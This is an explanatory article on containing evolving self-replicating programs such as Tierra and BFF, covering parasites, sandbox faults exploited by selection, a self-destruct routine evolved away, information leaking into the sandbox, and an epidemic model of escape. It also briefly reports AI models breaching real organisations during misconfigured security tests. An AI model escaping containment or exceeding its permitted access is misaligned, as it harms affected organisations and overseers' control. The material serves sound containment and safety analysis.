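# Containing self-replicating digital organisms while putting them to useful work

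## Digital organisms and how parasites evolve among them

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors, so a population of its copies evolves. Researchers have experimented with such programs and their simpler forerunners since the 1950s, mostly to watch evolution happen in hours instead of millennia. Some have also hoped to evolve useful software this way, which raises a problem of containment. A program that copies itself may spread to machines whose owners never asked for it, and the abilities that would make it useful outside a simulation could also let it survive there without permission.

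The broader term "replicator" covers anything that makes copies of itself, whether program, robot or factory, and whether or not it evolves. The computer scientist Tim Taylor lists the classic ingredients of evolution as variation, differential reproduction and inheritance (Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*). For programs, this means that a program copies itself, that some copies differ from the original and pass the difference on, and that the differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. The ecologist Thomas Ray described the requirements as self-replication in a finite environment with heritable variation (Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*). Once memory is full, programs that copy faster crowd out the rest without anyone having to choose between them.

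Computer worms copy themselves from computer to computer, and viruses copy themselves into other programs, but Ray (1991) observed in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that they do not evolve. This is because ordinary machine code is brittle. Almost none of the possible strings of code do anything sensible, so a random change to a working program nearly always breaks it, and a broken worm leaves no descendants. New versions of worms do appear, but people write them.

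### Before Tierra

The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern in a grid of simple cells that could build a copy of itself. Arthur Burks edited the work, which came out in 1966. The pattern uses its inherited description twice, first following it as instructions for building the offspring, then copying it into the offspring without interpreting it. Living cells do the same. But Taylor points out that von Neumann's automata do not repair themselves and that a disturbance from a neighbour can wreck them, so in practice they would not evolve.

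Nils Aall Barricelli produced evolution earlier, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953, with far simpler material. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated his experiments and describe the rules in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. The organisms are numbers in a row of 512 cells. At each step, a number copies itself to a cell as far away as its own value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. When two numbers land on the same cell, the collision can produce a changed number. Groups of numbers formed that could only copy themselves together. Other groups were parasites that copied themselves only next to a host group, which might or might not survive. Parasites therefore appeared in what Ashford and colleagues consider the first experiments of this kind, under rules that have almost nothing in common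 with the ones below.

In Core War, a game from the 1980s, players write programs that share one memory and try to disable each other. Any program can overwrite any other, which suits combat but hinders evolution, because neighbouring programs soon destroy any structure that arises.

### How Tierra works

Ray worked on tropical rain forests at the University of Delaware before he taught himself enough about computers to build Tierra, which he first ran on the night of 3 January 1990. Tierra is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and its programs can run only inside that simulation. Ray chose this design partly for safety. He started it with one self-copying program he had written, the ancestor, rather than waiting for replication to arise. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* gives the fullest account and is the source of the numbers in this section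 unless another is cited.

Tierra's organisms live in a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions, and each organism owns a stretch of it. No other organism can write to that stretch, which removes Core War's problem of programs overwriting each other. But any organism can read and run the code there, and all of Tierra's parasites depend on being able to do so.

Processor time serves as energy. Each organism has its own simulated processor, and the system runs each processor for a short slice in turn. The experimenter can give every organism the same slice or give longer programs longer slices. Equal slices favour short programs because they finish copying themselves sooner.

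To address brittleness, Ray borrowed an idea from molecular biology, where molecules bind if their shapes fit. In ordinary machine code, a jump names an exact address, which becomes wrong if the code moves. A jump in Tierra instead carries a short pattern made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction (0 and 1). The system searches outward from the jump for the nearest complementary pattern, so 0001 matches 1110, and continues execution there. The search extends up to a set distance, generally 200 to 400 instructions, and can find a match in another organism's code. Ray also cut the language to 32 instructions with no numbers inside them. Five bits encode 32 possibilities, so flipping any bit of an instruction gives another legal instruction.

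The ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of them are these pattern markers. It finds the patterns at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, allocates a free block of that length, and calls its copying procedure. This procedure is a loop that copies one instruction, reduces a counter by one, checks whether any instructions remain, and moves both pointers forward one place. It executes about ten instructions for each one it copies. A "divide" instruction then gives the daughter its own processor. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions, and each later one takes 813 because the mother program does not measure its length again.

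The system introduces errors in three ways. It flips one bit for roughly every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about one daughter in every 12 to 31 has a copying error. It also flips random bits anywhere in memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. Occasionally an instruction misfires, so that "add one" adds two or nothing.

A queue that Ray called the reaper determines which organisms die. Once memory is 80% full, the reaper removes the organism at the head of the queue. New organisms join at the back, and an organism moves forward when its instructions produce errors. Badly broken programs therefore die young and sound ones last longer, though most of them eventually die of old age. The reaper frees the memory but does not wipe it, so dead code remains until another program writes over it.

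Ray reports that Tierra typically holds about 375 individuals plus their unfinished daughters, a level it reaches after executing some 400,000 instructions. Its memory of 60,000 instructions has room for 750 ancestors of 80 instructions each, but it never holds that many. The reaper starts killing organisms when 48,000 instructions are in use, which is 600 blocks of 80, and some of those blocks belong to daughters that their mothers are still copying.

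### Parasites, resistant hosts and hyper-parasites

Parasites appear within the first few million instructions of a typical run. Ray traced one way a single flipped bit produces them. The ancestor's copying procedure begins with the pattern 1100. If the third digit flips, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of the organism. A program with this mutation therefore measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only the first 45 into its daughter, so the daughter has no copying procedure.

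The 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce alone, but it can use the copying procedure of a neighbouring ancestor. When the parasite calls for that procedure, the system searches for the matching pattern, finds it in the ancestor's block, and runs the ancestor's code on the parasite's processor. That processor still holds the parasite's location and length, so the ancestor's code copies the parasite.

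The parasite takes up 56% of the memory that the ancestor does, so a space that holds 750 ancestors could hold up to 1,333 parasites, though a population without hosts could not last. At ten executed instructions for each one copied, producing a 45-instruction daughter takes about 450 executed instructions, roughly 44% fewer than the 800 needed for an 80-instruction daughter. With equal time slices, that difference compounds. In the time one ancestor doubles five times and becomes 32, a parasite that always had a host within reach could double almost nine times and become more than 400. Most of this advantage would disappear if longer programs got proportionally more processor time.

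Parasites do little direct harm to their hosts. In *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, Ray compared a parasite to someone reading a newspaper over your shoulder. But parasites do fill memory that the host's daughters could have used. As parasites multiply, hosts become scarce, and most parasites no longer have a copying procedure within search range. Their calls fail, the failures count as errors, and the reaper removes them, after which the hosts recover. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in a cycle like that of predators and prey.

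Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas beside ancestors it persisted indefinitely. Populations of these resistant hosts kept parasites out for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite invaded. Ray tested fourteen other variants of the same length against the resistant host and none could invade, so the successful parasite's ability depended on something quite specific, which he did not identify.

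Ray worked out how the hyper-parasites operate. One of them has 80 instructions, the same number as the ancestor, but differs from it in 19. When a parasite runs this program's copying procedure, the procedure jumps into the hyper-parasite's reproduction cycle instead of returning control to the parasite. The hyper-parasite then measures itself again and writes its location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray compared this to a neighbour who rewires your electricity supply to the house next door while you keep paying the bill. Hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites to extinction.

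The survivors were now close relatives, and a 61-instruction type spread among them. It could reproduce only when a similar program lay just before it in memory, because each relied on its neighbour's markers to complete a jump. A 27-instruction cheater then appeared that sat between two of these cooperators and captured the processor as control passed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions, or hours to days on the computers of 1990.

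When Ray switched mutation off, the organisms went on evolving, which may be the most telling result for anyone trying to control such a population. Parasites copy sloppily, shuffling pieces of code between living, dead and half-built programs, and in communities that contained them this was enough to produce new variants. To stop a population from evolving during his ecological experiments, Ray had to set mutation to zero and also require every organism to breed true.

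All this certainly depends partly on Ray's particular design. This kind of parasite could not exist if programs could not run their neighbours' code, and Taylor remarks that Tierra's protected memory already leaves its programs relatively isolated from one another, which limits how they can interact. But parasites also arose in Barricelli's system, where the organisms were only numbers. The common factor seems to be that borrowing the means of reproduction takes fewer resources than carrying them.

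### What selection rewards

Tierra does not require programs to be useful, and they did not become useful. Ray (1995) argues in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* that, on a single machine, a much more complex program cannot beat one of twenty to sixty bytes that copies itself quickly, because the complex one takes longer to copy. If a program contains an instruction that does a job for someone else, it must copy that instruction into every daughter. A variant that loses the instruction copies itself faster, and its descendants take over.

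In Ray's experiments, where selection favoured short programs, the smallest self-copier to evolve had 22 instructions and executed 146 instructions to make a copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor, a 5.75-fold improvement. After a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray examined one survivor and found that its copying loop moved three instructions per round instead of one, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. The same organism had also acquired a way to double its share of processor time. Evolution did produce skilled programs, but all of their skill served copying, including the ability to get more processor time than the system was meant to allot.

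When Ray made time slices in Tierra proportional to program length, programs stayed at 80 to 89 instructions for a long while, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million executed instructions. When he favoured long programs outright, program length in one run passed 23,000 instructions. By his own account, though, all the work up to then concerned "wild" algorithms that did no useful work. To get useful work from digital organisms, it has to be rewarded within the simulation. Avida, a later system that resembles Tierra, does this by giving extra running time to programs that carry out specified computations.

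### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both begin with a replicator written by a person. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began without one. Their main experiment starts with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a tiny language called BFF. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or loop. Nearly all the rest do nothing. The system picks two programs at random, joins them end to end and runs the result, which can overwrite itself. It then cuts the result in half and puts the halves back. The system itself does not copy or score programs.

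The soup of programs stays disordered for a while, then in some runs it rather suddenly fills with copies of a few strings. The team detected this by compressing the whole soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. Out of 1,000 runs, 40% made the transition within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairings.

The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. To check whether replicators were already present in the random starting material, they stopped runs after 128 epochs, which is long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had made the transition. When they planted a working replicator by hand, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, so most single replicators die out before they spread. Random mutation also seemed unnecessary, since about half the runs made the transition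 with mutation off and a fixed pattern of pairings.

The effect also occurs outside BFF. In a variant of the language Forth, almost every run made the transition within 1,000 epochs. It also happened with the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80, emulated on a grid of 16-byte programs, where one family of replicators spread first and a more robust one later displaced it. It did not happen in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Replicators planted in SUBLEQ soups spread readily, but the team guesses that replicators of that length are too rare to turn up by chance.

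*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes two precedents. John Koza found self-replicating programs by random search among Lisp programs, and in 1990 Steen Rasmussen and colleagues saw copiers of just two instructions take over a shared memory.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that overlapped with the earlier one, revised part of the explanation in July 2026, after building a detector for individual replicators in *BFF*. It runs a program through five generations, each time next to random noise, repeats this several times, and checks whether at least 48 of the 64 bytes are preserved. The detector let them time a replicator's first appearance separately from its takeover of the soup, and compare the soup with random generation of programs.

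| Where the programs come from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF soup, programs rewriting one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful value added to the commands | 94,000 |

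Equally likely random bytes do about six times worse than the soup. Random bytes with a sensible share of commands do about ten times better than the soup, and the best mixture does about fifty times better (the paper gives roughly 25, which fits a count of interactions, not of programs). The soup compares better in a gentler test, where random changes alter the programs gradually instead of replacing them whole. With one byte in 200 changing per round, the soup needs 5 million programs, and only the best mixture beats it, at 1.9 million. The mixture with half commands needs 7.9 million, the soup's own proportions need 35 million, and equally likely bytes need 950 million. The results therefore depend heavily on the mixture, which was chosen by people who knew which bytes were commands.

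These figures also help explain the short runs of 2024. If one random program in 29 million is a replicator, a fresh soup of 131,072 programs contains one in about one of every 220 runs. If roughly a fifth of those replicators take over, that happens in about one run in 1,000. The team had observed three in 1,000. The two papers used somewhat different versions of BFF, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the starting soup almost never contained a replicator and that replicators had to arise later.

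Interaction between programs does explain how replicators take over. When programs mutate separately, a replicator has no other programs to overwrite. Knierim and colleagues also tried cancelling every interaction in which any copying took place. Replicators could not spread, but they still appeared, much more slowly, in 40% of runs by 50 million epochs.

A keeper can therefore get replicators without meaning to create them. This requires a language in which a short replicator exists, a very large number of programs, and, for a takeover, memory in which programs can overwrite one another. Leaving reproduction out of the design does not prevent it, and neither does rewarding something else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), the system let programs interact more often if they solved small mathematical problems, but it did not copy any programs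 itself. Replication arose anyway, along with problem-solving, because a program that copies itself overwrites one that does not, however good the other is at its task. The blocking experiment also shows that a keeper who watches only for takeovers, for instance by compressing memory, can miss replicators that are already present.

In these experiments, self-replicating code arose by chance inside simulations that all tolerate random instructions. The Z80 emulator, for example, wrapped every memory address back into the 32 bytes available, so a stray instruction could do no damage. Random code on a normal operating system mostly crashes, so the experiments are not evidence that it would start to replicate there.

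### Parasites inside and outside

The word "parasite" has two meanings here. In a simulation, it means an organism that reproduces by using another organism's code, but it can also mean a replicator that lives on people's computers without their consent. A program can be one without being the other. If somebody translated Tierra's 45-instruction parasite into the code of a real machine and released it, it could not reproduce, because it has no copying procedure and would find no host with a matching one. The ancestor is not a parasite in Tierra, but it contains all the code it needs to reproduce. If it were translated in the same way, it would become a parasite in the second sense as soon as it copied itself on a machine whose owner had not agreed.

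A parasite that runs on people's computers outside the simulation also harms its host more than one that only reads its neighbour's code. It uses the owner's processor and fills the owner's memory, so it is more like a digital parasite that takes its host's processor time. Ordinary worms already do this without evolving. In 1991, Ray worried about a worm or virus that did evolve, because people would find it hard to eradicate a program whose code kept changing.

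## The virtual machine as a barrier

Ray first planned to use a real personal computer instead of a virtual machine, according to *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992). Programs written in ordinary machine code would compete for its memory. The computer would have no connection to any other machine, a label reading "containment facility", and metal bars across the disk drive and the serial port. In late 1989 Ray took this plan to Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer at Los Alamos, where they worked on artificial life.

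A virtual machine does not protect much against carelessness or sabotage. Levy worries that somebody might move the organisms to one of the university's shared mainframes, from which they could reach the international network. A worm had disrupted that network a year earlier, and Ray's organisms, unlike the worm, could have evolved to resist removal.

Langton and Farmer's suggestion relied on Alan Turing's insight that any digital computer can imitate any other. Ray could invent a computer, give it a language that no real processor can execute, and run it as a program. If somebody took the organisms out of the program, their code would not run.

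The invented language also solved the problem of brittleness, because Ray could design it to tolerate mutations. He later doubted that his original plan would have led to much evolution. *The Virtual Machine* (Ray, 1996) points out that ordinary computers do not flip bits in their programs, crash when they run mutated code, and do not kill old programs to make room for new ones, so he would have had to modify the computer heavily. If a program had then spread to other computers of the same make, he thought it unlikely that it would keep evolving or even reproducing there unless they had been modified too. His argument is convincing for evolution but less so for reproduction, since the worm of 1988 copied itself on unmodified computers. An escaped organism's chances of reproducing would have depended on how much its copying relied on the modified system.

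### Why Ray called his organisms data

The real computer stores Tierra's memory as a long list of numbers. The simulator reads the next number in an organism, looks up the instruction it stands for, makes the corresponding change to the list or to the organism's simulated processor, and moves on. The real processor runs only the simulator and never executes the organism's numbers as instructions.

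Ray wrote in his 1995 proposal that on any real machine his organisms are "nothing but data". He thought they were no more likely to run there than a Macintosh program is to run on an IBM PC, or than the figures in a spreadsheet are to start copying themselves. By 1996 he was claiming "absolute security".

The argument combines two protections. The organism's code is in a language that no real processor runs, so it is useless to anyone who carries it out on a disk. While the organism is still inside, it can act only through the virtual machine, which limits what it can do. A simulation can have one protection without the other. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grew replicators on an emulated Z80, the organisms could act only through the emulator, but their code was in the language of a real processor.

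The Macintosh comparison is also weaker than it looks, because IBM PC programs will run on any Macintosh with the right software installed, as Ray himself mentions. Whether a string of numbers is data or a program depends on what reads it. Tierran organisms are programs on any computer with Tierra installed, and Ray hoped to have it installed on thousands of computers.

### A reserve spread over the internet

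By 1995 Ray was working at ATR, a research institute in Japan. He wanted an environment that would reward something more complicated than fast copying, and the internet seemed to offer one. Volunteers would run Tierra in the background on their own computers, and the organisms would live on the owners' unused processor time. That supply would vary by place and hour, so organisms that could find the idle machines ought to do well. Ray called the project a biodiversity reserve.

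The organisms would now have to travel between real computers, so the proposal adds several safeguards. One is that fixed software, the Tierra server, carries all the messages. The server is an ordinary program that a person has to download and install, and according to Ray's *Network Tierra FAQ* it does not mutate, copy itself or move across the network. When an organism executes a communication instruction, the server interprets the instruction and sends the message on the organism's behalf.

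A Tierra organism can send its daughters only to other Tierra servers. It can give any number as a network address, even a random one, but the server replaces that number with whichever address on its list of participants differs from it in the fewest bits. The organism also cannot reach the disk, or any memory outside the block that the server sets aside.

Ray also planned a hard limit on how much each organism could send, so that mutants could not flood the network. If traffic was still too heavy, he would charge organisms for network access, and selection would then favour those that used it less.

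Sun Microsystems hired an outsider, Tsutomu Shimomura, who was known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project's security. For a workshop in 1995, Ray collected offers of 130 computers from seven institutions, mainly to give Shimomura a running network to experiment on. Ray (1995) reports in *A network experiment* that the workshop did not use all of the machines and that Shimomura preferred not to experiment during it.

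Shimomura's general advice to the participants was to separate what they wanted the system to do, what they thought it did, and what it really did, which they might be able to learn only by testing. His specific worries were about people. Somebody might take over the reserve's combined computing power for a purpose the volunteers would object to, such as breaking codes. And the organisms' information about each machine's speed could reveal when its owner was sitting at it.

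Everyone at the workshop agreed that organisms running wild on the internet was not a realistic possibility. This was not an independent finding. 

Several participants worked on Tierra or similar systems, and Ray drafted the workshop's report himself. No one had run the hands-on test that might have challenged the consensus.

One participant in the project, Manor Askenazi, tried to take over the reserve. He built fast-copying organisms that were supposed to displace the wild ones and then kill themselves, leaving the memory empty for organisms carrying his own code. In *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, Ray (1996) reports that the organisms evolved to stop killing themselves before Askenazi could finish, and that he had not succeeded by June 1996. Selection protected the reserve in this case, but it would presumably also remove a self-destruct routine that the keepers built in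 for safety, because organisms that ignore such a routine leave more descendants.

### What ran on the network, and what evolved

The team began with four machines in 1996. That December it ran a test on about 140 machines at seven institutions in Japan, the United States and Europe. A run that ended in May 1997 used 156.

The organisms that seeded these tests were more complex than the 80-instruction ancestor. They consisted of "cells", each a separate simulated processor running the organism's code. Some cells copied the code, and sensory cells looked for a good machine for the daughter. The seed organisms of 1996 had only one sensory cell, but in January 1997 the team introduced a version with eight. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes its mature form, which has ten cells. Two each copy half the code. The other eight each collect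 data on a different machine, then compare the processor time available per organism, and the daughter goes to the machine with the most.

For about a year, evolution kept removing the sensory cells, whether the seed organism had one or eight. In the December test, organisms soon stopped comparing machines and worked through the list in order. Later they lost their one sensory cell and chose destinations at random, which used fewer resources and evidently worked well enough. A bug was partly responsible, because it let organisms see only about the first fifteen machines on the list, however long it was. In November 1997, after Joseph Hart had fixed this and a few other bugs, the sensory cells survived prolonged evolution for the first time, on sixty machines inside ATR.

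Some genes then duplicated. Ray (1998) reported that the reproductive cells used one copy and the sensory cells used the other, and that the two copies gradually diverged in structure and function. In a later summary in *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray adds that the sensory cells had split into two groups with different tasks, so the organisms had three types of cell where the seed had two.

Ray had hoped for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms, but the tests produced only one additional cell type. He acknowledged that evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. His accounts of the tests mention no escape, but organisms this simple did not test the barrier severely.

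### Faults in the imitating software

Ray's argument assumes that the virtual machine software has no faults an organism could exploit, that this software never evolves, that the organisms have no other way out, and that nobody translates them into code for real machines. His own tests are relevant to all four assumptions.

In May 1996 the team ran the new network organism on four machines for five days with mutation switched off. When they repeated the test with mutation on, the system quickly crashed with segmentation violations, errors that occur when a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. The fault was in the Tierra server, the virtual machine that served as the barrier. Mutated organisms had executed new instructions that the team had not properly tested, and several of those instructions were faulty. The team took about two weeks to fix them.

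The episode doesn't suggest that an organism came close to escaping. The operating system stopped the server, as it would stop any program that made such an error, but it was a second barrier, outside the one Ray's argument describes. The episode also shows why a mutating population tends to expose faults in the software around it. Programmers often look for faults by feeding a program random input, and mutants supply such input continuously.

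Selection can exploit a fault further than random input can, because an organism that benefits from the fault leaves more copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) publishes 32 first-hand stories of surprises from people who evolve programs. One of its four categories covers cases in which evolution revealed and exploited previously unknown software or hardware bugs.

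In one case, Robert Feldt was evolving a system to brake aircraft as they landed. Some solutions scored almost perfectly because they produced forces too large for the simulator to store, which it then recorded as zero. In another, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by moving so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the enlarged board and crashed. Tierra's organism that acquired a double share of processor time is a similar case. We can't tell from the collection how common such cases are, because people sent in the stories they found most surprising.

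All of these faults brought a reward inside the simulation, whether a better score, a win or more processor time. To escape from Tierra, an organism would need a fault that made the real processor run its numbers as instructions, and those numbers would have to make sense in a language in which the organism had never evolved. For the organism to spread, they would also have to form a working self-copier. A partial escape would produce no extra descendants, so selection has no obvious way to build a full one step by step.

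That is probably the main reason Ray's organisms stayed put, though he gave a different one. It would not protect a simulation whose organisms already use the real machine's language, or one in which access to the outside brings a reward.

### A barrier that stays the same, and people who change it

Ray's second assumption is sound in the sense he meant. The server does not mutate or reproduce, so selection cannot adapt it to help the organisms. But Ray's team changed the server repeatedly to fix bugs, cut traffic and give organisms new instructions, and new instructions caused the crashes of May 1996. Every new version needs testing, and on a network of volunteers the old versions stay in use until somebody replaces them.

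### Channels in and out

No organism left the virtual network, but the organisms' traffic caused problems on the real one. On 14 February 1997 the team received a complaint that Tierra was flooding a network with messages, and withdrew to machines inside ATR to look for the cause.

Much of the flood consisted of requests for data about other machines. Organisms made these requests with an instruction that mutants sometimes used far too often. The team had already applied the remedy from the proposal, counting each use as ten ordinary instructions, which reduced the problem but did not end it. This penalty works through selection, so it takes generations to have an effect and has none on code without ancestors. Tierra periodically killed every organism on a machine and filled the memory with random instructions. If a bug then kept new organisms from arriving, the machine executed random code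 for hours, and on average one instruction in 64 was a request for data. The team finally removed the instruction from the language.

A digital organism can harm computers outside its simulation without being able to run on them. In a full-scale test in August 1997, Tierra accounted for as much as half of all traffic in and out of some sites and overloaded the line at sites with slower connections. The team concluded that Tierra's normal level of activity was too high, and planned to send all traffic between sites through servers that would measure and limit it.

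The virtual machine also let information in. The proposal says that organisms will not be able to sense real machines, yet the data they received included the speed of each server, which depended on what the machine's owner was doing. In the December 1996 test, Tierra went to sleep for twenty minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse, so the organisms could in effect detect people. Of roughly half a million speed readings, 37% were zero, which meant that Tierra was asleep on that machine. Ray left this channel open deliberately because he was counting on the variations in speed to drive the evolution of complexity, which was the reason for using a network.

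Any machine could also join the list of participants by sending a server a message, so the boundary of the reserve depended partly on who chose to do so.

### Translation into native code

The last assumption fails in Ray's own proposal. He wanted to harvest useful organisms, remove their ability to copy themselves, and possibly translate them into code that runs directly on the customer's computer, because interpreted code is slow. Translation removes both protections, since the program is then in a language the real processor can run, without imitating software in between. The removal of reproduction is a separate safeguard, and it then has to work by itself. The virtual machine is a strong barrier against organisms getting out unaided, but it doesn't stop people who have a reason to take them out.

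### The comparison with email

Ray also compared Tierra to a mail program. No one can control the people who write the messages, and some of those people are malicious, but Ray thought their messages cause no problems on the network because they are just data. He considered the messages from Tierra's wild organisms equally harmless in transit.

Four years later, in March 1999, the Melissa virus spread around the world by email in an attached document. When a recipient opened the document, the recipient's own software ran the code inside it, which mailed copies to other people. The mail programs worked correctly. They carried data, as Ray said, and the data became a program when the recipient's software ran it.

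Machines that receive Tierra organisms routinely run them, since an organism must be run to live. The comparison is therefore accurate about how organisms travel but omits what happens when they arrive. The Tierra server protects the machine's owner by running each organism inside a virtual machine, where its instructions cannot touch the owner's files. Victims of the Melissa virus had no such protection, because their software let a document act on the rest of the computer.

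### Barriers that people set up wrongly

A well-designed sandbox can still fail to contain even a simple program if somebody configures it wrongly or misunderstands what it is connected to. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. These models were not digital organisms, but a virtual machine for digital organisms depends just as much on the people who set it up.

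## Why useful work and survival outside call on the same abilities

People also have good reasons to open a barrier on purpose, because an organism sealed inside a simulation can do little for anyone outside it. The worry about opening it rests on a short argument:

1. To do useful work in the world, a digital organism needs access to real data, the power to act on other systems, speed, persistence, and skill on systems it has never met before.
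2. A replicator that lives on people's computers without their consent needs the same things.
3. So changes that make a digital organism more useful also tend to make it better at living outside as a parasite.

Ray, for example, expected the organisms in his planned network reserve to become good at finding their way around the internet. In *Harvest Time* (Ray, 1995), a chapter of his proposal, he therefore called "autonomous network agents" their most obvious application. He thought software for controlling robots or recognising voices and images was a much less likely application, because organisms on the network would not normally come across the relevant data.

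An agent of this kind that compares prices for its owner needs much the same skills as a replicator living on its own. The agent has to read pages that nobody prepared for it, send requests, finish before the prices change, carry on when a machine fails, and cope with sites its breeder never saw. The replicator has to learn which machines exist, send copies to them, copy itself faster than people delete it, survive when a machine shuts down, and run on computers that no keeper set up.

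The argument is weakest on access. The price agent can use its owner's computer because the owner lets it, whereas an escaped copy has to get access without permission. An agent could therefore be excellent at its job and still be unable to survive elsewhere. Persistence differs too, since users look after a program they find useful but delete a parasite when they notice it.

How far the abilities overlap depends partly on what selection rewarded. Ray wanted organisms to evolve mostly by natural selection, with people looking for useful abilities afterwards. Selection in his reserve rewards spreading from one machine to the next, so any useful organism found there would already be good at spreading, at least between Tierra servers. In Avida, by contrast, an organism gets running time by carrying out specified computations, which requires no skill at moving between computers.

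### When a replicator can spread

An escaped organism's prospects depend on how many working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. The average is the reproduction number, R. For a replicator that spreads between computers, a simple formula is

R = c × p / d

where c is the number of copies it attempts per day, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the share of copies that people remove per day.

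The formula restates a model of computer viruses that Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White published in 1991. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes the model using two rates. The birth rate, corresponding to c × p, is the chance per day that an infected machine infects another. The death rate, corresponding to d, is the chance per day that somebody discovers the infection and cleans the machine.

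In an example with invented numbers, an escaped organism tries to copy itself ten times a day, one attempt in 500 succeeds, and people delete 5% of the copies each day. So c = 10, p = 0.002 and d = 0.05. On average, a copy lasts 20 days, makes 200 attempts and succeeds 0.4 times, so R = 0.4. The escaped organism leads on average to 0.4 copies, those lead to 0.16 more, and so on. The average total, including the escaped organism, is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7.

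Suppose the keepers improve the organism's skill on unfamiliar systems enough to double its chance of success. R rises to 0.8 and the average total to five copies, but the population still always dies out eventually. If the chance of success triples instead, R is 1.2, and the population can keep growing.

Even then it usually doesn't, because people may well delete the only copy before it makes another. In the simplest birth-and-death model, the next thing to happen to a copy is either a successful copying, at a rate of 0.06 per day, or its removal, at a rate of 0.05. Removal comes first with probability 5/11 and copying with probability 6/11. Call the chance that one copy's line eventually dies out q. After a successful copying there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, so

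q = 5/11 + (6/11) × q²

The solutions are 1 and 5/6, and the smaller one applies when R is above 1. The chance of lasting growth is therefore 1/6, or about 17%. In general it is 1 − 1/R. If ten copies escape on separate occasions, the chance that at least one starts lasting growth is about 84%.

The danger therefore does not climb evenly with ability. Doubling the organism's success rate took the average outbreak from 1.7 copies to five, and tripling it made an outbreak possible that only the supply of computers would limit. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give the equation behind Kephart and White's model. With n infected machines out of N, and in the notation used here, it is

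daily change in n = c × p × n × (1 − n/N) − d × n

The bracket slows the spread as uninfected machines run out, and the number of infected machines, n, settles at N × (1 − 1/R), where the two terms balance. With a million computers and an R of 1.2, that is about 167,000 infected machines. An outbreak ends by itself if R is below the threshold of 1, but people may have to end it if R is higher. The chance of lasting growth rises gradually above the threshold and is only 1% when R is 1.01.

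They might have time to do so, because in the example the population above the threshold grows by about 1% a day and takes some 70 days to double. White and colleagues found that growth can be slower still, even roughly linear, when people share software mainly within small groups.

Each ability in the argument affects a term of the formula. Speed raises c, data about other machines and skill on unfamiliar ones raise p, and persistence lowers d. If the organism can't send anything to another machine, c is zero, and so is R, however capable the organism is otherwise. Because the terms multiply, keepers need to keep only one of these abilities low enough, but a network agent needs all of them for its job.

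### What happened with real viruses

Most PC viruses of the early 1990s hardly spread. By 1995, IBM's researchers had monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years. White and colleagues report that thousands of viruses existed for DOS, the PC operating system of the time, but that fewer than 10% had ever turned up in an incident on these machines. Ten viruses accounted for more than two thirds of the incidents in the latest year. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to their being below the epidemic threshold.

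These programs were designed to spread. An organism that escaped by accident would presumably do worse on average, unless its keepers had already given it the abilities described in the argument.

A program's R, like a disease's, also depends on its surroundings. According to *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemics, the R of measles can range from 12 to 18 across populations where nobody is immune.

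The Brain virus, which researchers first observed in October 1987, shows how much a program's spread can depend on the way people use computers. It spread on diskettes and became active when somebody started a computer from an infected one. Early PCs had no hard disk, so people had to start them from diskettes. As hard disks became common, people stopped doing so, and Brain had few opportunities to spread. IBM's group came across it several times between mid-1988 and mid-1990 and then only once more, in early 1992. Brain declined without anyone having to defeat it. Conversely, an escaped organism that had failed to spread in a test might succeed a few years later because people had started to connect or use their computers differently.

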